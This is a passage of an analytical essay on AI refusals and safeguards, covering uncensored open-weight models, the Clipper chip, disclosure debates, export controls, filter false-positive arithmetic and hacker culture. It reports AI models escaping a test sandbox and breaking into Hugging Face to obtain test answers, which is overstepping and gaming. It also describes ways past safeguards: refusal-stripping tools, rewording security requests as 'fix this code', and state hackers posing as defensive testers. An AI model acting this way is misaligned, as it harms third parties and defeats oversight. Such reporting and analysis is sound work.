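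The 25% figure should be read with caution, because GPT-5 again did the sorting unchecked and the definition is broad enough to include some tools that a security tester might use on a client's network. The researchers labelled the other 75% "ambiguous", so the results have no category for plainly harmless applications, although 16% of the total process documents. The 25% is also a share of programs, not of users or crimes. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or roughly seven each, so most probably have few users besides the people who wrote them.

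### How much friction remains

Garcia and colleagues conclude that taking down an original model barely affects whether people can get it. Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, and other people made about 1,800 copies of a single producer's 192 originals. This is good evidence that nobody can recall an uncensored model, but the study also shows that users depend heavily on a few accounts and one convenient program.

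Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that five accounts had 60.6% of the tracked downloads. (The paper's abstract gives this as the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65, but the results name five.) Hartford's Dolphin models power 30% of the GitHub applications, largely because Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command, offers them by default. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications.

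The timing also suggests that convenience matters more than the supply of uncensored models, since developers seem to have built on whatever was easiest to install. Until November 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of a model's internals. Then Weidmann released Heretic, which removes them with a single command, and the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. But the number of new applications had begun to climb months earlier, as Ollama matured, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025.

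If so, Hugging Face and Ollama could make uncensored models noticeably harder to use. Triangle104, one of the three accounts that made most of the copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed models. This could have been a test, but Garcia and colleagues had already finished collecting their data, so they could not measure whether its users switched to other copies or gave up.

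Friction of this kind would probably fade, because compressing a model is largely automatic and other accounts could take over the work. Weidmann is also preparing to keep Heretic available if hosts start removing altered models, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. A determined criminal would find a copy. The people most likely to give up are those unwilling to spend an evening searching, who include both the impulsive and the merely curious. Removing whole accounts would also affect people who have no interest in uncensored models. RichardErkhov, another of the three large accounts, had published more than 26,000 models, and only 6% of its output was uncensored.

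### Muffett's argument from Unix

In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, Alec Muffett argues that efforts to guard weights will matter less as models improve. He is responding to a report that advised labs to protect their weights from theft. Muffett, who began working with large computers in 1985, writes that he has seen first-hand the failure of controls on the source code of the Unix operating system, on cryptography, and on the copying of music and films.

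Muffett's main example is Unix. AT&T, which owned it, gave universities the source code under strict legal conditions, but people largely ignored them, and programmers secretly copied and hoarded the code. This went on from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux, a free system that works much like Unix, became a credible replacement and AT&T's secret lost its value. Muffett sees AI moving faster. Less than two years after the press reported the first leak of a big company's model, people were running models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 computers for fun. He concludes that the way to compete is to give work away and keep innovating, and he thinks China, Japan and India might do so while the West hesitates.

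He was right about China. Garcia and colleagues report that the share of new uncensored repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed near half. Over the whole period it was 38%. Most of these models derive from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's wide availability rather than any preference for Chinese models.

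The history of Unix is weaker evidence about copying. By Muffett's account, illicit copies circulated for twenty years without making Unix a commodity. Linux did that, and its developers had written their own system and chosen to publish it. The equivalent in AI is a lab that decides to release its weights, as Alibaba did. A lab can also decide to keep its weights private, and Muffett grants that the report's security advice is good practice for something like a company's personnel database. If a lab follows that advice successfully, nobody gets an illicit copy to circulate.

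Cryptography differs from AI mainly in the computing power required. Anyone who understands an encryption method can write the program again, which is why Schneier's textbook was enough. Rebuilding a leading model from a description takes an enormous amount of computing power, and even running one is expensive. The download page for a recent Chinese model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. By comparison, 41% of entries in the 10a Labs count have between 3 and 8 billion, the range best suited to home computers. Most of the models that people alter are therefore far smaller than those that worry governments most.

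Muffett's argument is strongest on skill, because Heretic reduced a specialist's job to one command. Other barriers may fall similarly as hardware improves.

The comparison with music ignores how quickly models go out of date. A song copied in 2003 sounds as good now as it did then, but hardly anyone would bother to steal the first LLaMA today. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Keeping the best weights secret therefore delays the spread of an ability by a few months. That is little help if the aim is to stop the ability from ever spreading, but a software company can fix a lot of flaws in four months.

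### Leaving the skill out of the model

Since people can strip refusals from published weights, a lab may try to keep the model from learning a dangerous skill at all. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training.

As that extra training grew, the model became steadily better at attacking software, though nobody had set out to teach it to. Maier (2026) reports this in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, citing the company's announcement. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the training text and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept general coding tasks. It removed them only from these later stages, so the model may have learned something about attacks when Moonshot first trained K3.

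Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. Both had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. For each task, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

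Removing the data therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still succeeds about four times out of five. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, 85.7%. An attacker could therefore download V4.1-Flash, which did slightly better on this test than K3.1 Pro.

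Moonshot did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and it seems to have achieved that modest aim. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company published the weights in early November. In December, AISI found that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. The removal kept K3.1 Pro behind the newest closed models, but it did not make the model safe to hand to an attacker.

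Moonshot may have had legal reasons as well. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Heretic can suppress a refusal because the model still has the underlying ability, but it cannot supply training that the model never had. Somebody would have to gather the missing material and train a very large model on it, which takes more money and skill than running one command. Removing data probably works best when the dangerous knowledge is easy to separate from the useful kind. Michigan Public mentions early research in which removing material about biological weapons from the training data reduced harmful answers. Hacking knowledge is harder to separate, because a programmer who repairs a flaw and a criminal who exploits it both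 have to understand it.

Another option is to delay release. Z.ai, also a Chinese lab, did this with the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay leaves the model's abilities intact and gives other people time to prepare for them.

### From ineffective to wrong

A person who thinks these measures achieve little still needs another reason to call them wrong. The usual reason is that a rule that burdens honest people and stops nobody else is not worth having. That argument is sound, but it requires evidence about both the burden and the benefit, and the answer varies with the measure. A novelist who meets a trained refusal loses an evening finding another model. Moonshot's removal of data makes its model somewhat less useful to anyone testing their own software, and they cannot restore that usefulness by changing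 a setting.

Weidmann's fear that the powerful will keep unrestricted models to themselves is serious, but it assumes that controls work, since nobody could do that if copies always escaped. The fear is consistent with the claim that copying defeats control only if controls restrain ordinary people and fail against everyone else, as the encryption rules did when Netscape obeyed them. That has not happened so far, at least on Hugging Face, where a curious teenager can download the same uncensored models as a criminal.

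Because published weights cannot be recalled, there is also reason to be careful before release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has stressed that a lab can publish withheld weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. Zimmermann relied on the same fact in 1991, when he released PGP early so that Congress could not take it back. His decision looks good in hindsight because PGP mostly protects the people who use it. Publishing a model that can break into networks needs a different justification, since the people at risk are mostly not the ones who downloaded it.

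## Whether restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers

A model that can break into networks can also help people find the weaknesses in their own. Many programmers object to refusals on security topics for that reason. They argue that honest people accept a refusal while criminals get around it, so the rule leaves everyone less safe. This is right only if the restriction deprives defenders of something important and attackers can easily avoid it. Programmers made the same argument in disputes long before AI, and it was stronger in some than in others.

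### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency, had designed for telephones. The idea was to protect calls from eavesdroppers while letting police with a warrant listen in. Cryptographers call this key escrow, because somebody other than the user holds a key in trust. It worked like this:

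1. The manufacturer gave every chip a serial number and a secret key. Two federal agencies each stored one part of that key, and neither part was any use alone.
2. When a call began, the two phones agreed on a new key for that conversation.
3. The chip encrypted the conversation key with its own secret key, then added its serial number and a checksum, a short number for detecting tampering. It sent this bundle down the line, encrypted with a key common to all Clipper chips. The other phone would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was right.
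4. Police tapping the call opened the bundle and read the serial number.
5. They presented their warrant to both agencies, which released the two parts of that chip's secret key.
6. By combining the parts, police could recover the conversation key and listen to the call.

Buying the Clipper chip was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government wanted it. A drug dealer who expected a wiretap had no reason to choose a phone whose calls the police could decrypt when other strong encryption already existed. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so most outside experts could not check it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the checksum was too short on the bundle of data the police needed to decrypt a call. One random bundle in 65,536 would pass, so a determined user could have a computer try bundles until one passed, and the police would be unable to decrypt the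 call. The plan had effectively ended by 1996.

The argument that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers was about as strong as it gets in the case of the Clipper chip. Honest buyers got a phone with a backdoor that a thief or corrupt official might exploit, while criminals could buy a different phone.

### Full disclosure

A second dispute was over how to disclose software flaws. In the early 1990s, people who found flaws usually reported them to CERT, a government-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which told the software company privately. Many system administrators complained that companies then did nothing for months. In 1993 some of these administrators started Bugtraq, a mailing list that published flaws in full, often with working attack code.

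Supporters of full disclosure reasoned that criminals trade flaws among themselves anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps defenders ignorant. A treatise on locks had made a similar argument after the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked two of London's most trusted locks in 1851. It defended public discussion of locks' weaknesses, saying that thieves already knew more than anyone could teach them. Supporters also thought that public embarrassment makes companies fix flaws, and they were largely right. In 2010 the economist Ashish Arora and several colleagues estimated that publicly disclosing a flaw made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

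But published attack code also helped attackers, most of whom do not find flaws themselves. In 2001, after a run of destructive worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft complained of "information anarchy", arguing that researchers had shown the worms' authors how to build them. Fixes existed for several of the flaws the worms exploited, but many people had not installed them.

Most security researchers eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the company privately, sets a deadline, and publishes when a fix is ready or the deadline passes. Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, has used a 90-day deadline since 2014. Researchers thus accepted a restriction on dangerous information, but unlike most AI refusal policies, it has a deadline, which also puts pressure on the company.

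### The controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some forty countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the list of controlled items. European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and many human rights groups wanted controls.

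The drafters defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections, and then extracts data or changes how another program runs. They restricted the tools for creating and operating it and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. But a researcher's demonstration of a flaw also defeats protections and changes how a program runs, so explaining it to the company that has to fix the flaw could count as exporting technology. An American who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence before reporting it.

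The US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls in 2015, but shelved them after receiving more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal complications. Katie Moussouris, who had created Microsoft's first programme for paying people who report flaws, joined the American experts who renegotiated the text. She recalls in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (June 2026), published by Luta Security, the company she founded, that the original wording risked "catastrophic delays for defenders". In 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks, but kept the controls on spyware.

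The restriction did harm defenders, and it was rewritten to fix this. The original wording covered a technique that both attackers and defenders use, so the rewrite added exemptions based on purpose. Such exemptions are harder for an AI filter to apply, because it can detect the technique in a request but has to infer the purpose.

### Claude Fable 5 and the security leaders' letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with unusually strict limits on security work. The company trained refusals into the model and also screened conversations with filters called classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch so that fewer harmful requests would slip through. The classifiers also blocked requests that could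 help either attackers or defenders, such as finding flaws in a program.

Security workers noticed Fable 5's limits at once, and these quickly became a joke in the field. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes online complaints that the model would not perform basic defensive tasks.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the restrictions. Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to assess the Amazon study, writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 programs with known or planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues. It refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", which it did, and after several manual steps they had scripts that tested whether the fixes worked. In her view this was ordinary defensive work, and nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic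 adds that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

When the government responded with its export-control order and Anthropic switched the model off, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organized the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* in protest. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter asks the government to lift the order and to base any future rules on scientific evaluation and a democratic process. It argues that a model can't write secure code unless it can judge whether code is insecure.

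Two of the signatories' claims are hard to reconcile. They write that Anthropic's models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, so withdrawing them does little to stop attackers, but also that the order took the best models away from defenders. If other models are nearly as good, defenders have lost little too.

These points can be reconciled if Fable 5 mattered most to people with less skill. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) that other models could match it when experts gave them sophisticated supporting software, but that Fable 5 needed much less of this software and less careful instruction. A small hospital's only IT worker would benefit from this more than a large bank's security team, and so would an inexperienced criminal. The point therefore does not clearly favour defenders or attackers.

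There is good evidence that defenders benefit from strong models. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 flaws that it fixed in one version of the Firefox browser. Every Firefox user gained from those repairs. Peter Swire, a professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told the magazine that cutting off foreign defenders also endangers Americans, because an attack on major European banks would hurt the United States.

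Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. A blocked request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding "is the daily work of defense". She wants to remove only the guardrails most likely to obstruct defenders or add heavily to computing costs.

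### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Two weeks later, a real attack tested her warning. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. From there the intruder collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. An AI agent carried out the whole attack in thousands of small steps.

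Hugging Face's AI monitoring flagged the intrusion. The security team then needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading hosted models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face puts it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

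The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The model helped them reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The job took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". People who cite the case to argue against refusals often omit that caveat. The advice is easier for Hugging Face to follow than for most companies. One reader asked whether a small organization without powerful hardware could do the same, and another replied that four compact AI computers would be enough.

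The attacker's identity complicates the story further. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been measuring how well they could hack, so it had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers it uses with customers. The models could install software packages in the test environment but had no direct internet access. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the package system, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them.

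Before it knew this, Hugging Face had written that no usage policy bound the attacker. That was correct, but because OpenAI had lifted its own restrictions, not because a criminal had evaded them. According to a later OpenAI technical report, the guardrails in the company's public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The case supports both sides, because guardrails obstructed the investigators, but similar guardrails might have stopped the attack if OpenAI had left them on.

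### How many blocks fall on honest users

A filter can be accurate and still block mostly honest people, because honest people send most of the requests. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests about security, of which 1% are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It would block 9,500 malicious requests and 49,500 legitimate ones. This pattern is typical of any search for something rare.

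| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Let through | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 59,000 blocked requests, 49,500 (84%) are legitimate. If only 0.1% of all requests were malicious, the legitimate share of blocked requests would be 98%. The filter lets through 95% of legitimate requests, but people who see only the blocked requests, such as annoyed programmers on a forum, will conclude that it is hopeless.

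The 84% does not tell us whether the filter is worth having, because the two kinds of block have different consequences. Let *H* be the average harm that blocking a malicious request prevents and *C* the average cost of blocking a legitimate one. The filter does more good than harm if

9,500 × *H* > 49,500 × *C*,

which means that *H* has to be more than about 5.2 times *C*. If a wrongly blocked programmer loses ten minutes, the filter breaks even when the average blocked attack would have cost its victims 52 minutes. That is a low bar, given what a successful attack on a hospital costs.

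The break-even point is higher if attackers can get help elsewhere. If nine out of ten blocked attackers get the same help from an open-weight model, the filter prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the break-even point is nearly nine hours. Attackers can also reword a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts are not independent, and a company can close the account of somebody who keeps trying.

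The harm to defenders varies just as much. A programmer checking an old script probably loses about ten minutes to a block, but a team with an intruder in its network, as at Hugging Face, may lose far more.

A filter can also be worthwhile overall while its strictest setting is not. Suppose a filter handles a million requests, 10,000 of them malicious, and moving to the strictest setting raises the share of malicious requests caught from 95% to 99% but also raises the share of legitimate requests blocked from 5% to 10%. The stricter setting stops 400 more malicious requests and blocks 49,500 more legitimate ones, about 124 for each. Moussouris's complaint about the July classifier is best understood as an objection to this kind of trade-off. Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether she is right.

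### Coin Center and what criminals use

Coin Center, a Washington group that defends cryptocurrency and open networks, thinks the issue was settled in the 1990s. Its *America Should Out-Open China* calls rules that bind only defenders "friendly fire" and presents the Hugging Face case as "the lesson of the first Crypto War all over again". It argues that criminals and hostile states were never going to use the Clipper chip, and that a deliberately weakened defensive tool eventually loses to an attacker's tool without such limits.

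Refusals differ from the Clipper chip in two ways that weaken the comparison. A Clipper phone had a weakness built into the buyer's own protection, whereas a refusal leaves the user's defences as they were and withholds help with improving them. A criminal who avoided Clipper also lost nothing, because the alternatives were at least as good. One who avoids the leading hosted models has to use models that are a few months behind, and the best of those need expensive hardware.

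How much that matters depends on which models criminals use, and the evidence suggests that many prefer mainstream ones. In 2024 the security company Trend Micro found that most chatbots sold in criminal forums were ways of getting past the refusals of existing commercial ones. In 2025 another company, Cato Networks, examined two products sold under the name WormGPT, supposedly a chatbot built for crime. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on a model from Mistral.

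Refusals frustrate some attackers. Google's threat analysts reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers were using Gemini for research, translation and fixing code. Gemini made them more productive but gave them no new abilities, and their attempts to use publicly available jailbreaks failed.

More capable attackers have since done better. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign against about 30 organizations and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers got Claude to do most of the work by dividing the attack into innocent-looking tasks and telling it that it was helping a security company with defensive tests. A few of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic noticed and closed the accounts. The hackers exploited the leeway that defenders ask for, which is a problem for anyone who wants models to take users at their word. But Anthropic could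 stop them only because they were using a hosted model.

These studies come from companies that mostly see their own services or what criminals advertise. Nobody can observe attackers running open-weight models on private machines in the same way, so the figures probably understate such use. The studies also predate the open models of late 2026, which are much better at hacking. Coin Center's claim that restrictions don't constrain attackers was too strong for 2025, but it becomes more accurate as open models improve.

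### Biology

The argument about defenders comes from computer security, where defenders have an unusual advantage. Once a company finds a flaw in its software, it can remove the flaw from millions of machines within days by sending out a fix. Many machines miss the fix, especially old equipment in hospitals and factories, but finding flaws early still helps.

Human bodies are much harder to repair than software. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December, and most of the world waited longer. A virus spreads by itself in the meantime, so someone who released an engineered one might do enormous damage before any defence was ready, even if defenders had the same AI model.

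Fewer people also need the most dangerous details in biology. Almost every programmer has to deal with security flaws, but few biologists need to know how to make a virus more contagious. A refusal on that subject therefore may prevent much more harm and obstructs fewer defenders. In the filter's terms, *H* is larger and the number of wrongly blocked requests can be smaller.

That supports only narrow refusals. Vaccine researchers and public health laboratories work with dangerous organisms, and a filter triggered by ordinary biology obstructs them just as Fable 5's filter obstructs programmers. Moussouris mocks a biological filter that flagged a question about flatulence in bees. How much a model's advice helps someone who lacks laboratory skills is also uncertain. But a filter that blocks an honest researcher usually causes only a delay, which is far less harmful than a pandemic.

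### Verified access

Labs have tried to spare defenders through verified access, in which a person or organization proves its identity and purpose and then gets a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which offers Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme in June. OpenAI's scheme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. In September, OpenAI said that the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model would at first go only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

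Verifying users could greatly reduce a filter's wrongful blocks. In the example above, suppose verified users send 80% of the legitimate requests and are exempt from the filter. Wrongful blocks fall from 49,500 to 9,900. If no criminal gets verified, the filter still stops the same 9,500 malicious requests, and honest users' share of the blocks falls from 84% to about half.

How much restrictions hurt defenders depends partly on who is given access. Moussouris expects that most of the organizations that most need AI's help will never qualify for Mythos. The volunteer who maintains a widely used free program may have no employer to vouch for them, and an attack may come before they could get approval. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its scheme only after OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face. In August 2026 an industry letter on OpenAI's website called on AI companies to provide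 access, money and training, particularly to poorly funded defenders of critical infrastructure. Letting defenders register before an emergency would be easier than making up for their absence during one.

Hackers have a more basic objection, which is that verified access relies on credentials like the degrees and positions that Levy's hackers ignored. It also makes a private company the judge of who counts as a defender. These are real drawbacks, but a lab could reduce them by accepting a record of responsibly reported flaws in place of a job title. The alternatives to verification are to refuse everybody or to trust whatever users say about themselves, as Claude did when Chinese hackers said they were running a defensive test.

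### The pause on cryptography research

In December 2026, the defenders facing restrictions were the AI labs' own researchers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One worry among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has since disputed such reports.

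Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for cryptography that resists quantum computers. They urged everyone to move to those standards faster. The companies are keeping their methods secret and have restricted access to the findings.

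They defended the research itself on the same ground as the old supporters of full disclosure, writing that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If a rival finds the same weakness first and says nothing, the defenders lose time they could have spent replacing the system.

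Careful disclosure is harder here than with an ordinary software flaw. A company can repair a program within 90 days, but replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government systems takes years, and publishing a method early would help attackers throughout that time. Knodel (2026) therefore argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Complete silence is also risky, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once a method exists. Announcing a weakness while withholding the method, as the labs did, gives defenders a reason to act without showing attackers how to exploit it. However, outsiders then have to trust the labs' description of the danger.

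Goldwasser's case for research also applies outside the labs, but the statement offers less to researchers there. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. University cryptographers develop such attacks as part of their work, so that people can stop using weak systems in time. The models will probably refuse to help them unless the labs extend verified access to them.

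## How much of the resistance comes from hacker culture

People who object to refusals often sound like the hackers and cypherpunks of earlier decades, but that doesn't show that they got their ideas from them. A teenager who has never heard of Levy or Barlow may also resent a computer that won't answer. Four kinds of evidence would point to inheritance rather than mere resemblance:

- The same people or organizations took part in the earlier disputes.
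- They cite those disputes as a reason for their view of AI.
- They share practices or vocabulary that they are unlikely to have invented separately.
- They held the belief before AI gave them a reason to.

The strongest evidence that someone's resistance comes from hacker culture is a belief they held before AI, since they can't have adopted it just to argue about AI. Citing an old dispute is the weakest evidence, because anyone can do it. In 2000 Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, said that Linux had "the characteristics of communism", as the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recalls in an article on open-weight AI. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter defending distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The letter describes distillation as part of a tradition of improving existing technology that has driven innovation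 "since the rise of the open-source software movement". Microsoft may have sincerely changed its mind about open source, but the letter is poor evidence that its view of AI comes from hacker culture.

### Advocates and security researchers

EFF meets all four tests. It represented Bernstein in the 1990s, and his lead lawyer, Cindy Cohn, later became its executive director. It cites his case in opposing the export controls of 2026. It also applied the idea that code is speech to cryptocurrency long before ChatGPT. In a post, EFF recalls telling New York's financial regulator in 2014 that the First Amendment protects the code of digital currencies.

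This history explains EFF's opposition to government control of AI, but EFF does not oppose refusals in general. It defended Anthropic's right to refuse the Pentagon, and it accepts some regulation. Eight days before the export-control order, its analyst Guariglia (2026) discussed "options for responsible government interventions" with a House subcommittee in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*.

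Coin Center was founded only in 2014, but cryptocurrency came partly from the cypherpunks. Hal Finney, who received the first bitcoin payment in 2009, had been on their mailing list and had worked on PGP with Zimmermann. Coin Center calls open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency "fronts in the same fight" over whether lawful technology must give governments a point of control. When an OpenAI executive warned in July 2026 that open models would lead to "full AI communism", Coin Center's Peter Van Valkenburgh objected that nobody had called Linux communist, although Ballmer had done so.

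Techdirt, a blog that Mike Masnick started in 1997, spent years attacking copyright and internet laws that it considered harmful to free speech. It has mocked the Trump administration's plan to review leading AI models, but it describes the Biden administration's similar plan as thoughtful and careful. It also dismisses the venture capitalists who said they were defending open innovation against Biden. Techdirt's suspicion of clumsy government is clearly older than the dispute over AI, but the blog doesn't oppose every rule.

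Several critics of Fable 5's restrictions also took part in the earlier disputes. Karn tested the encryption rules with Schneier's textbook, and Moussouris helped rewrite the controls on intrusion software. Security researchers have also brought their vocabulary to AI. In 2022 the open-source developer Simon Willison named attacks that slip instructions into the text a model reads "prompt injection", after "SQL injection", a much older attack on databases. Willison (2026) agreed with Moussouris that it was absurd to treat "fix this code" as a jailbreak that justified export controls.

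The tradition these researchers inherited already accepts some limits, such as coordinated disclosure. That may be why Moussouris wants better filters rather than none.

### Builders and jailbreakers

The volunteers who alter open models are a more mixed group. Weidmann has the clearest link to free software. He wrote free programs for the Linux desktop in the 2010s and distributes Heretic under a GNU licence. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, he calls the safety training that Heretic removes "censorship". Hartford bases his argument on ownership and consumer choice as much as on any hacker text.

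Other builders have ties to cryptocurrency. Nous Research, which trains open models that seldom refuse, raised $50 million in 2025 in a round led by Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 841 transcript* (2025), the presenter introduced Nous's work as "ethical AI without any boundaries". The cryptocurrency backing suggests a link to the cypherpunks, but also that investors expect a return.

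The best-known jailbreaker is anonymous and goes by Pliny the Liberator. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), Pliny explains their philosophy with the slogan "information wants to be free", adding that there may be a few exceptions. They also object to companies acting as judges of morality.

Pliny had no technical background before chatbots, and told VentureBeat (2024) that they had never jailbroken anything before. Asked why they did it, they began with temperament: "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." They also mentioned freedom of information, a wish to show that guardrails are fairly useless, and the hope of avoiding a conflict between humans and a future sentient AI. They speak, too, of "liberating the AI", a motive with little precedent among earlier hackers, who jailbroke iPhones for the benefit of people.

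Pliny's working habits are much closer to the hacker tradition. Pliny publishes their methods, and Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* describes a group of 28 hackers around them that turns down work if it can't release the resulting data. Pliny did not take part in a $30,000 Anthropic contest after demanding that the data be open. But Pliny seems to have started jailbreaking before taking up the hacker ethic. Pliny can still belong to the tradition, since most of Levy's readers also joined it late, but the tradition wouldn't explain why Pliny started jailbreaking.

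Alex Albert, a student who ran a popular website for jailbreaks and went to work for Anthropic later in 2023, gave a simpler motive. He told Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, that getting an answer the chatbot had refused to give felt like unlocking the next level. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, placed him in a Silicon Valley tradition going back to the 1950s, when people learned to manipulate the telephone system. The word "jailbreak" comes from the iPhone, but Albert's pleasure in solving a puzzle is weak evidence that jailbreaking chatbots comes from hacker culture, because people with no connection to that culture also enjoy puzzles.

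This table applies the four tests to each group.

| Group | Took part in earlier disputes | Cites them | Shares practices or vocabulary | Held the belief before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coin Center | Since 2014, on cryptocurrency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Techdirt | Yes, on copyright and internet law | Not in its post on model reviews | Some | Yes |
| Veteran security researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
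| Volunteers who alter models | Some | Some | Yes | Some |
| Pliny | No | Only the slogan | Yes | No sign of it |

### What users say about their motives

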